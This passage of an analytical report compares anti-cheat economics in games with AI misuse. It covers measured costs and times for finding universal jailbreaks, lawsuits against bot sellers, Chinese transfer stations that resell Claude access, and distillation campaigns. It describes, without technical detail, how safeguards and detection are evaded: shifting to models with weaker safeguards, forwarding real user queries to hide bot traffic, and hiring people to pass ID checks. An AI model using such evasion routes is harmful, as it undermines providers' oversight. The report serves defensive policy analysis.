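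Security probably improved. At the older design's rate, testers making 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average. If the attempts were independent, the testers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic had also changed the payments and half the questions by then, so the comparison is not exact.

The maximum bounty was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the round of testing. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. That is encouraging, but an unclaimed bounty may only mean that the right people didn't try for it. Nobody in the bounty programme found such a jailbreak for the version with a small and a large classifier either, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. A bounty also can't win over someone who wants the answers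 for an attack, because that person isn't choosing between two sums of money.

Even a successful jailbreak may not give its user the model's full ability. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of very hard science questions correctly, but its score fell to 32.3% with one jailbreak and 49% with another. A jailbroken model is often worse than the normal one, unlike a sword duplicated through a game exploit, which is as good as the original. The large gap between the two jailbreak scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's ability less.

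### How long it takes an expert

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from the earlier model, using a flaw that was already public. For the later model, the expert had to invent a new method, which took more than 7 hours.

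This roughly fortyfold increase is an achievement, but it applies to only two selected models in the area that companies defend best. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports times of about 5 hours for biological misuse and only 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. It also found almost no relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks, so companies can't expect more capable models to be better protected. The differences depend mostly on how much work a company puts into its defences.

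In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and estimated how much an attacker with its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area. According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the cost was $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyberattacks alone, and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

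These figures are part of the price index for AI misuse, but they measure only the cost of finding a jailbreak. People who copy one from a forum pay nothing. FAR.AI also held back some of its attacks, and says that a skilled attacker could do better than its automated tools. The gap between the models matters more than the exact prices, because an attacker who needs an answer that any of the four models could give will use the one that is cheapest to jailbreak.

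### Removing the ability itself

The speed check that stopped teleporting is one use of a general design called the authoritative server, in which the server decides everything important. NCC Group, a security company, gives the example of a shooter in which the player's computer can report only that the player fired in a certain direction. The server then works out whether the shot hit anyone and how much damage it did. This can make the game feel slower, because the player's computer has to wait for the server.

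The nearest equivalent in AI is a model that never learned the dangerous skill, because no jailbreak can extract knowledge the model doesn't have. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026. It removed cybersecurity-related material from the model's training text and practice tasks, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. The approach is especially attractive for open-weight models because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

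Removing the material took away only about a sixth of the model's improvement over its predecessor on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without these limits. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the previous model's score as 33%.

An authoritative server works better because its designers can separate what a player may request from what the server decides. Programming and hacking are harder to separate. A model that is good at finding mistakes in code will be fairly good at finding the ones that let an intruder in, even if it has never read about hacking. Removing harmful material from a model's training data may work better for skills that depend on rare facts, such as how to make a particular weapon. The UK AI Security Institute mentions early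 evidence that this can prevent a model from learning dangerous skills while leaving useful ones intact, but says it is still unclear how precise the method can be.

An authoritative server doesn't prevent every exploit either. In EVE, CCP's own server created the free materials, so keeping control of the game state away from players' computers didn't stop the exploit.

Removing a skill from an AI model also takes it away from people who would use it well, such as a hospital's security team defending against intruders. A provider of hosted models can keep the skill and offer it only to vetted users, as Anthropic does with Mythos, but a developer that publishes its model's weights has to choose one level of ability for everyone.

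## Lawsuits, criminal law and payment channels

An operator can ban accounts and fix its own software, but it can't close a shop that sells bots or cheats. To do that, it needs a court, the police, or a company the seller depends on, such as a payment processor.

### Why Blizzard won against Glider

A player who runs a bot breaks a contract with the operator. The bot's seller may not have signed one, so the operator can accuse the seller of interfering with its contracts with players, or of helping players infringe the game's copyright. In the United States, the operator can also sue under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids selling tools that get around technical barriers protecting copyrighted works.

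Blizzard tried all three theories against Glider. In October 2006 its lawyer visited Donnelly's home and threatened to sue unless he stopped selling the bot and handed over his profits. His company, MDY, sued first and asked a court to declare Glider lawful. The court found against MDY on all three theories. In April 2009 it entered an agreed judgment of $6.5 million, nearly twice what Glider had earned by September 2008. MDY had already suspended sales in March 2009, according to Engadget's *Glider down for the count* (2009).

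Callahan rejected the copyright theory in the appeal ruling of December 2010. Running World of Warcraft copies its software into the computer's memory, which players may do only under Blizzard's licence. Blizzard argued that anyone who ran a bot lost this permission, so every session with Glider made an illegal copy. Callahan held that the ban on bots was only a promise by the player, not a condition of the licence. She gave the example of someone who may make one copy of a book but has promised not to read the last ten pages. That person would infringe copyright by making a hundred copies, but would only break the contract by reading to the end. The distinction seems right, because without it a company could make breaking any rule of its game a copyright infringement.

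Blizzard won under the DMCA instead. Players already had the game's code and its separate pictures and sounds on their own disks, and could open them without encountering Warden. But they could see the live game world only by connecting to Blizzard's servers, and Warden checked their computers first. Callahan held that Warden controlled access to a copyrighted work and that MDY was selling a way past it. The law doesn't require the barrier to be strong, so Blizzard could win even though Glider usually evaded Warden.

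Callahan upheld the order against selling Glider but overturned the copyright finding behind much of the $6.5 million. She sent the contract-interference claim back for trial. MDY had evidence that Donnelly read Blizzard's rules before he began selling Glider and concluded that they allowed bots, and that Blizzard explicitly banned bots only later. An operator that wants to bring this kind of claim should have an explicit rule in place before anyone starts selling the tools it prohibits.

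### Bossland in Germany and the United States

Another company, the German firm Bossland, began selling bots for Blizzard's games in 2010, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, decided two cases in Blizzard's favour. According to Beckendorf (2017), in *[DE] Supreme Court rules on bot software*, the court held in October 2016 that Bossland had infringed copyright while making its bots, because it had copied the game's software for business although its licence covered only private use. In January 2017, according to Beckendorf (2017), in *[DE] Supreme Court rules on illegal sale of bot software*, the court ruled that selling the World of Warcraft bots was unfair competition and prohibited the sales. It found that players had validly agreed not to use bots, and that Bossland was deliberately obstructing Blizzard's business by getting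 around its protections. Beckendorf reports no damages in either case. Collins and colleagues mention only a German ruling in Bossland's favour, which gives the wrong impression of how the dispute ended.

Bossland withdrew the German version of its main bot, Honorbuddy, but kept selling elsewhere. Mein-MMO reported that the company also told customers that court costs and low sales were hurting it, and that it cut their "lifetime" licences to two years.

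Blizzard won a default judgment of $8.74 million against Bossland in March 2017, in *Blizzard Entertainment, Inc. v. Bossland GmbH*, from the US District Court for the Central District of California. Bossland had argued that the court had no authority over it and stopped responding after it lost that argument, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Blizzard awarded $8.6m in Bossland lawsuit*. Almost all of the award was the DMCA's minimum of $200 for each of 42,818 violations. The order covered only the United States, and Bossland went on offering all its bots, according to 3DTested's *'Overwatch' Bot Maker Ordered To Pay Blizzard $8.7M*.

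Later that year Bossland gave up Honorbuddy and several other bots. Collins and colleagues count this as a success for legal action. But PCGamesN reported that Bossland blamed both the six-year legal dispute and Blizzard's scanning of players' computers. Mein-MMO's *German WoW bot Honorbuddy gives up after ban wave* adds that Blizzard had banned many Honorbuddy users a few days earlier and seemed to have found a way to detect the bot within minutes. The lawsuits had drained the company's money, and the new detection probably made its product impossible to sell. Bossland's bot for Final Fantasy XIV, another company's game, stayed on sale at first.

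### Bungie's cases

Starting in 2021, Bungie, which makes the shooter Destiny 2, sued a series of cheat sellers. The table lists the results alongside the earlier American cases.

| Seller | How the case ended | Award | Part under the DMCA | What happened to the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDY (Glider) | Trial, then appeal in 2010 | $6.5 million before the appeal | Appeal upheld one DMCA claim | Off sale from March 2009 |
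| Bossland | Default, 2017 | $8.74 million | $8.56 million | On sale until late 2017 |
| Wallhax | Agreed judgment | $13.53 million | All of it | Shop still sold cheats for other games in 2023 |
| AimJunkies | Arbitration, 2023 | $4.40 million | $3.66 million | Shop offline by late 2025 |
| Veteran Cheats | Default, 2023 | $12.06 million | $11.70 million | Destiny 2 cheat removed, shop stayed open |
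| Lavi Cheats | Default, 2023 | $6.7 million | $5.58 million | Seller moved the cheats to another website |

Callahan found MDY liable under the DMCA in 2010, and DMCA damages made up most of every later award in the table. Collins and colleagues were therefore wrong when they wrote in 2024 that they could find no record of anyone successfully using laws such as the DMCA against a cheat seller. They discuss several of these cases, but describe the Bossland and Lavi Cheats judgments as copyright victories.

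Some of these precedents are stronger than others. When a defendant doesn't appear, the judge generally accepts the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the default judgments are weak evidence of how a contested case would end. AimJunkies contested its case in arbitration, where a developer testified that he had reverse-engineered Destiny 2 and tried to get around Bungie's bans, according to TorrentFreak's *Bungie Wins $4.3 Million Award Against Cheat Seller in Arbitration*. The Ninth Circuit upheld the award in *Bungie, Inc. v. aimjunkies.com* (2024), but it considered only whether the hearing had been fair, and its decision isn't binding precedent. Callahan's ruling is still the best authority on how the DMCA applies to bots and cheats.

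AimJunkies itself had asked for arbitration, under a clause in the same Bungie licence that its customers were breaking. It also accused Bungie of violating AimJunkies' terms of service by reverse-engineering its cheat. A jury later found AimJunkies liable for copyright infringement too, the first such verdict against a cheat maker. The jury set the damages at the company's profits of $63,210, while the DMCA award was 58 times as large.

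The difference comes from how the DMCA sets damages. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each violation without proof of the operator's losses. In *Bungie, Inc. v. Mihai Claudiu-Florentin* (2023), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington ordered the owner of Veteran Cheats to pay $2,000 for each of 5,848 downloads. He had taken in about $25 per sale. At those rates, a seller who saw more than a 1-in-80 chance of having to pay in full would expect to lose money.

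Few sellers are likely to pay in full. The owner of Veteran Cheats lives in Romania and had sold $146,662 worth of the cheat, far less than the court awarded. The owner of Lavi Cheats lives in India. In *Bungie, Inc. v. Kunal Bansal* (2023), the same Washington court claimed authority over him because he advertised in English, priced in dollars and sold to Americans. The court entered a judgment against him, but it can't seize a bank account in India.

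The lawsuits protected Bungie but helped players of other games much less. Collins and colleagues found that by 2024 only one of the sued sites they discuss, ring-1, still sold a Destiny 2 cheat, although all of them were still in business. Insider Gaming reported that AimJunkies still advertised cheats for more than 100 other games after its legal losses. Its site was offline by the time AimJunkies abandoned its last appeal in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *Bungie’s Copyright Battle Against Cheat Seller AimJunkies Ends with Final Capitulation*.

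A lawsuit can also identify people a ban would never reach. *Order Granting in Part Plaintiff's Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) records that the owner of Wallhax agreed to a judgment of $2,000 for each of 6,765 downloads. With his apparent cooperation, Bungie identified two more people behind the cheat, one of whom also decided to cooperate. Bungie later won another $16.2 million under the DMCA and the laws on racketeering and computer fraud, according to TorrentFreak's *Bungie Wins $16.2m, Destiny 2 Cheat Dev Violated DMCA, RICO, CFAA*.

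### Where selling cheats is a crime

Cheating in a video game isn't a crime in most countries. Collins and colleagues name South Korea and China as the main exceptions. South Korea's game industry law makes it a crime to make or distribute programs that interfere with a game without the operator's approval. The law also bans trading in bot-earned currency as a business, but it doesn't ban every private sale of game currency.

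Chinese prosecutors have used general computer-crime laws against cheat sellers. In 2021 Chinese police, working with the game company Tencent, arrested ten people over a cheat business with revenue of about $76 million. Collins and colleagues mention a case against another leading Chinese cheat site, with an estimated income of at least $350,000 a month. The threat of prison did not stop either business from growing large, but police could close them in a way that an American civil court could not.

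China's rules on currency trading are weaker. Regulations from 2009 limit what people can do with virtual currency they buy from an operator, but these are administrative rules and don't clearly cover coins that players earn. The trading company in Zheng's study is formally registered and rents an ordinary office, which suggests its owners don't much fear the police.

The effect of the criminal laws is hard to measure. Collins and colleagues left Chinese and Korean shops out of their price survey, partly because the laws there differ, so the survey can't show whether cheats cost more where selling them is a crime. Even if they do, the higher prices might be due to better detection or identity checks.

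### Payments, marketplaces and advertising

A seller can replace a website in an afternoon but has far fewer options for accepting money from strangers. The cheat shops that Collins and colleagues studied typically took bank cards, cryptocurrency, or services such as PayPal and Stripe. If Stripe closes a seller's account, the seller has to pass another company's checks or persuade customers to use cryptocurrency. If 80% of a shop's customers pay by card and half of those won't switch, the shop loses 40% of its sales, and the game operator doesn't need to detect any cheaters to cause that loss.

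Payment companies also keep records that can be used in court. Stripe's records, which Bungie obtained by subpoena, determined the damages against Veteran Cheats. Such records matter because sellers can understate their revenue, and the AimJunkies arbitrator found that its owner had done so substantially. But Bungie used Stripe as a source of evidence, so the Veteran Cheats case doesn't show how well a seller would survive if payment companies cut it off. The shop's site stayed online after the judgment but without its Destiny 2 cheats, according to PC Gamer's *Bungie lawsuit ends with Destiny cheat-seller on the hook for $12M*.

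Marketplaces are easier for sellers to replace. After eBay's ban, for example, new brokerages opened. Discord, a chat service, prohibits communities that openly sell cheats, but sellers find loopholes. Collins and colleagues found that the Discord community of one shop, Sky Cheats, had 12,167 members, with 1,681 customers online at once.

Search engines and advertising matter most for customers who don't yet know a seller. Collins and colleagues began their list of cheat shops with ordinary Google searches, and a curious teenager could find the shops the same way. Removing those results might keep some people from ever subscribing, though it would hardly affect existing subscribers.

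Payment processors can also punish the wrong people, because they can't easily tell cheating software from a harmless add-on. A small developer who can no longer take card payments may go out of business before anyone reviews the decision. Requiring a court order first, or at least giving developers a right of appeal, would reduce that risk.

### Legal action against AI resellers

Microsoft has already used this approach against people who resold access to AI. In December 2024 it sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in a Virginia court. Microsoft said the group had stolen customers' keys to its hosted OpenAI models and sold access along with tools for bypassing the safeguards, and that buyers used them to make sexual images of celebrities. It sued under the DMCA and computer fraud and racketeering laws, the same combination Bungie used against Wallhax. The court let Microsoft seize a website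 central to the operation, and some members began blaming one another. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft could seize the website without help from those governments, but arresting anyone there would require their cooperation.

A case like this is easier when the keys were stolen. Many resellers in China instead pay for accounts and break the terms of service, which is closer to running Glider than to theft. The DMCA may also be harder to use for AI than for games. World of Warcraft's live display is a copyrighted work, whereas American courts have refused copyright for work that an AI produces without a human author. A provider would probably have to argue that the reseller got around a barrier protecting its software, even though the customer receives only the model's answers. Contract claims avoid this problem, but they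 help little if the account holder gave a false name.

Distillation raises the same difficulty, since the copier may have only asked questions and kept the answers. The White House issued a memo on distillation in April 2026. A memo can direct American agencies, but it can't create a new crime or bind a company in China.

Feldman and colleagues argue that the US government has the means to act against the resellers, who advertise on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. The United States could act against some of these channels without other countries' help, but not against the payment services.

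| Action | Who would have to act | Does it need help from a foreign government? |
|---|---|---|
| Close the reseller's accounts with the AI provider | The provider | No |
| Remove advertisements from GitHub | GitHub, an American company | No |
| Seize a web address managed in the United States | An American court | No |
| Remove advertisements from Telegram | Telegram, based in Dubai | Not if the company agrees |
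| Remove Taobao listings or block WeChat and Alipay payments | Chinese companies | Probably, unless they agree |
| Arrest a reseller in China or collect damages there | Chinese police or courts | Yes |

Bungie could get Veteran Cheats' sales records because the shop used an American payment company, but the records of a reseller paid through Alipay are in China. China's police have helped Tencent against cheat sellers, but they have much less reason to help Anthropic enforce a ban on Chinese customers. The American government could threaten the payment companies with sanctions, but cutting off WeChat or Alipay would disrupt ordinary payments for a huge number of people who have never bought access to an AI model.

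## The resale of access to AI models

Like gold farmers, the people who resell access to American AI models in China open accounts in bulk, use them against the operator's rules and sell what they get from them for real money. The resellers' product comes from the AI company's own computers, while a gold farm's workers have to play the game to produce coins.

The trade centres on businesses that Chinese developers call transfer stations (中转站). Each runs a server outside China and controls a pool of accounts with Anthropic, OpenAI or another American company. A customer's software sends each request to the transfer station, which forwards it through one of its accounts and returns the answer. Anthropic, for example, sees only an account that appears to be in a permitted country.

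Nobody has a reliable count of these businesses. The Information put the number at thousands to tens of thousands, according to *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), a column on a South Korean technology news site. *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (IANS, 2026) repeats only the higher figure.

### Who does what

Qian drew on public discussions and informal conversations and found that almost nobody in the trade runs the whole chain. Most participants do one or two of these jobs and may never deal with the rest.

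| Part of the trade | What it does | Closest counterpart in games |
|---|---|---|
| Account suppliers | Open or buy accounts in bulk | Farms that create accounts in bulk |
| Verification services | Supply phone numbers, or people who pass identity checks | Sellers of phone confirmations |
| Transfer stations | Forward requests, take payment and replace banned accounts | Gold trading companies |
| Smaller resellers | Buy access wholesale and sell it on shopping sites | Small gold websites |
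| Customers | Use the model | Players who buy gold |

The customers include professors, students, programmers, hobbyists and companies, but also people who want to misuse the models. In September 2026 Anthropic described a Chinese app studio that relied on resellers to run a network of more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people on apps that promised real humans.

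Someone used another account to help write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Such research can have legitimate uses, and Anthropic's classifiers did not block the request. Because the account's history mixed these customers' requests, it would have been little help in judging this one.

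### Why closing accounts doesn't end the trade

When Anthropic closes one account, the transfer station sends the next request through another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a single network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Closing 1,000 of them in a day would remove about 5% of the network's accounts, and few customers would notice. Some businesses specialise in replacing banned accounts within 24 hours, according to 안.

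Closing a whole transfer station doesn't help much either, because its suppliers and customers can move to another one. Qian estimates that a replacement can be running within hours. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 resellers of AI access, four of which had closed by the time the paper was finished. But 11 of the 17 ran their services on freely available open-source software, so newcomers don't need to build much to replace a seller that closes.

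Chinese law may help keep the sellers small. Offering an AI service in China without registering it is illegal, but the authorities usually ignore small businesses, and Qian notes that the risk grows with size.

The best evidence about the effect of removing one link comes from a campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second pool. Some accounts in that pool also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The three companies had apparently used the same resellers, so the supply of accounts did not depend on any one company.

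Resellers are also moving to accounts that look more respectable. IANS reports that, as American companies tighten their controls, resellers have set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business agreements with Anthropic or Amazon. IANS relied on a South Korean newspaper's summary of The Information's story, so the details are third-hand.

### How access can cost a tenth of the official price

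AI companies bill software developers by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. According to Qian, resellers usually charge about 1 yuan (14 cents) for tokens that officially cost $1. Some charge 10 cents or less.

*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) reports even lower prices. The ten cheapest of the 49 resellers it tracks charge 94% to 98% less than the official price. These extremes don't show what a typical customer pays. Lenhard also gives a misleading example, in which 425 yuan buys $3,333 of Anthropic credit, so $1 buys "$0.13" of usage, but 0.13 is the price in yuan of each dollar of credit. At about 7 yuan to the dollar, $1 would buy roughly $55 of usage.

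These prices are too low for sellers to be paying Anthropic's normal rates and adding a margin. Participants and outside investigators give several explanations, some backed by much more evidence than others.

| Source of the low price | How it works | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Free credits | Suppliers open many accounts to collect Anthropic's $5 trial credit | Reported by participants; Lenhard saw similar abuse at another company |
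| Shared subscriptions | Many customers share one $200-a-month plan | Reported by participants |
| Discounts and unused allowances | Suppliers resell access meant for schools, companies or other users | Reported by participants; Anthropic confirms fraud in its education and start-up programmes |
| Stolen cards and keys | Somebody else pays for the access | Documented by Anthropic; share of the trade unknown |
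| Substituted models | A cheaper model answers in place of the advertised one | Researchers found signs of it at three services |
| Inflated usage | The customer pays for more tokens than necessary | Reported by participants; hard to separate from poor service |
| Sale of logs | The seller records customers' conversations and sells them | Reported by participants; Anthropic describes one buyer |

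Several Chinese developers said in the trade's public discussions that cheap access only attracts customers and that the real profit comes from the logs. Logs of a programmer working with Claude contain real problems and tested solutions, which makes them valuable for training another model. In May 2026 Qian called the systematic sale of logs unverified. In September Anthropic reported that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors. If Anthropic is right, there is a market for logs, but nobody has shown how much they sell for or how many resellers sell them. This evidence is not enough to support 안's conclusion that income from logs covers the losses on cheap tokens.

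The same defence would affect these sources of supply differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that customers sharing a $200 monthly subscription can use $2,000 worth of tokens a month at the official price. At 14 cents on the dollar, the seller collects $280 a month. The account has to last about three weeks to cover its cost, so the seller loses money if it is banned in the second week. A seller who paid with a stolen card profits from the first request, and a ban only prevents further profit.

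A free account with $5 of credit earns its supplier 70 cents. If confirming an American phone number costs 26 cents, the average in the Cambridge index, the supplier has 44 cents left for all other costs. Adding 50 cents to the cost of opening an account would therefore make selling these accounts unprofitable, but would hardly affect shared subscriptions.

Anthropic can also raise resellers' costs without finding them, by giving less free credit and allowing less use on flat-price subscriptions. But honest newcomers would then get a shorter trial, and heavy users would get less for their money.

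### Why the price doesn't behave like the price of a cheat

Collins and colleagues found that cheats cost more in games with stronger defences. Qian considers Anthropic's block on Chinese users the most rigorous of any AI company's, yet resellers sell Claude for far less than Anthropic does. The block may still have raised costs, because the discount is measured only against Anthropic's official price. Cheats have no official price because game operators don't sell them.

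A fair comparison would track the resale price of Claude as Anthropic added new controls. Qian and Lenhard published their prices in May and June 2026, after Anthropic's identity checks began in April, so their figures can't show whether the checks made access more expensive.

Even a complete record of advertised prices might miss the effect. Customers notice immediately when a cheat stops working, so its developer has to repair it and recover the cost. A transfer station that has to pay more for accounts can keep its price the same and send more requests to a cheaper model. Suppose it charges 14 cents for a dollar's worth of Claude, but only half of the answers come from Claude. The customer is then paying 28 cents for each dollar's worth of Claude. If the share falls to a quarter, the effective price doubles to 56 cents while the advertised price stays the same. Anyone compiling a price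 index for AI access would therefore have to test what the sellers deliver.

### What the buyers get

Heeks analysed the risks of the gold trade as an information failure, in which one side of a sale knows much less than the other. A player who pays a website for gold can't tell beforehand whether the seller will deliver. But they can count the coins on arrival, and one seller's coins are as good as another's. Buyers of resold AI access get an answer within seconds but may never learn which model wrote it.

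Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at the German research centre CISPA, tested whether resellers deliver the models they advertise. They found the 17 services by searching the published code of academic papers for unofficial addresses, then searching for other projects that used the same addresses. The services appeared in 187 papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services.

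The researchers then tested three popular services in depth between September and December 2025. They compared eight models at each service with the same models bought officially, for a total of 24 comparisons. Qian and 안 both overstate the audit by writing that it covered all 17 services.

To identify the models by fingerprinting, Zhang and colleagues sent each one a fixed set of questions and compared the style of its answers with a database of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the best match was not the advertised model. Three more matched the right model but differed noticeably from the official version. When the researchers tested the method on models they controlled, it wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time. At that rate, they would expect fewer than one false positive among the 24 cases, so false positives can't explain most of the failures.

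Fingerprinting is less reliable at identifying the replacement. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese open-weight model. But it scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics competition, where a model that small should have done far worse. What the services sold probably differed from the official GPT-5 in some way, but it may not have been GLM-4-9B.

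A buyer can receive the right model from a reseller and still get a much worse product. In the audit, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The fingerprint matched Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, which counts against the usual explanation, given by Qian and 안, that the resellers swapped in a different model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers used the real model but reduced the amount of reasoning it did before answering, which would save them money.

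The researchers found no relation between a service's price and how much accuracy it lost, but with only 24 cases from three sellers, they could easily have missed a moderate one. Some of the suspect models cost as much as the official version or more. One service charged the full official price for its suspect GPT-5, so a substitution there would have increased the seller's profit without making access any cheaper. The audit did not test Claude, so it is only indirect evidence about how resellers can sell Claude at a tenth of its official price.

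Zhang and colleagues compare the trade to a "market for lemons", the economists' term for a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Suppose an honest reseller pays 12 cents to deliver a dollar's worth of the real model, a dishonest one pays 3 cents to deliver an imitation, and both charge 14 cents. The dishonest reseller can cut its price to 10 cents and still make a profit. The honest one can't match that price without losing money, so customers who see only the prices will leave it. Some resellers now use badges to claim that their models have passed verification, and testing sites have appeared to check such claims, but a seller could pass the test and switch models the next day.

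The deception also affects people who never bought anything, because a researcher who tests a reseller's "Gemini" may publish a result about another model or a weakened version of Gemini. Under one jailbreak, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on a scale of how harmful its answers were, while the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. A researcher who tested only a resold version would have concluded that Gemini was safer than it was.

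Buyers in both markets give the seller something besides money. A power-levelling customer hands over a game password, which they can change afterwards. But a company that sends private code through a transfer station can't get it back, and would struggle to find out who had bought a copy.

### Copying models through resold accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. It said they had collected more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, and that MiniMax was responsible for most of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

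Anthropic wrote that the network with more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers, so the number of accounts is not a measure of distillation alone. Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House mistook a large general market for something a few companies had built for themselves. The accounts a company used may therefore also have served many other people, and would probably have existed without that company.

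Anthropic has since reported larger campaigns. In June it told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used nearly 25,000 accounts for almost 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September it had attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and accused seven companies in all.

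| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No new figure |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | None | 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |
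| SenseTime | None | No figure |

The periods differ, so the table can't rank the companies or show how fast distillation grew. Anthropic may also have become better at tracing accounts to their users.

The companies also differed in how easy they were to detect. At its peak, Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Few people could keep that up by hand, although software run by a programmer might. Moonshot sent about 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or fewer than six per account per day.

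According to Anthropic, Moonshot also secretly forwarded questions from users of its Kimi model to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept some of the exchanges for training. 안 points out that artificial questions tend to resemble one another, while real ones are varied and blend in with normal use. Forwarding real questions therefore removes the repetition that makes a bot easy to find. The practice also deceived Moonshot's customers, who had not agreed to send their data to an American company.

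According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own transfer station through a shell company. The station resold access to only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that its purpose was to collect conversations. This would be similar to a game company secretly running a gold-selling website to study a rival's players.

In one campaign, Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because of the model's safeguards. It then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff chose those models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Providers usually can't see this kind of displacement, and Anthropic saw it only because Zhipu kept using a Claude model.

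### How the accused replied

The published replies have come mainly from Chinese officials and commentators. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quote Tian Feng, who said that distillation is a common technique and that Anthropic wanted to hold back Chinese AI. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

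China's commerce ministry made a similar argument in September, after three American security agencies had named six Chinese companies in a joint warning. According to 안, the ministry said that companies all over the world, including American ones, use distillation. That is true, and Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate, but it isn't a defense against the charge that the companies used false identities and stolen cards to get the models' answers.

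Critics in the West accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The comparison weakens Anthropic's moral position but does not affect whether the accounts were fraudulent.

The evidence for one US government accusation is weaker. In July, the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China rejected the claim and said that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Outside researchers objected that nobody had produced evidence (Shen,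 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot sending nearly all its forwarded requests to Opus, a different Claude model, so it gives little support to the claim about Fable.

Anthropic competes with these companies and cites distillation as a reason for stricter American export controls, and outsiders can't inspect its records. Still, some of its evidence is unusually direct. It matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and SenseTime had Claude write the software for its distillation. 안 cites a report that the September findings led China's internet regulator to question all seven companies and then concentrate on DeepSeek and Moonshot, perhaps because both had sent Chinese police or surveillance data to an American company. 안 discloses that he helps MiniMax sell its products in South Korea,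 although his column repeats the accusations against it. The regulator's interest makes it more credible that the two companies sent this data, but neither that interest nor Anthropic's figures can show how much distillation improved the Chinese models.

### Paying people to pass identity checks

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced photo ID and selfie checks, which were meant to be harder to get around than phone number checks. Anthropic can now require a photo ID and selfie check when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail.

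The trade responded by finding real people to pass the verification checks. Qian reports that agents recruit them in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America. She relies on informal conversations and desk research, so the scale is unknown. But something similar happened earlier with Worldcoin, a project that scans people's eyes to prove they are human. Middlemen obtained scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya, and the scans sold for less than $30.

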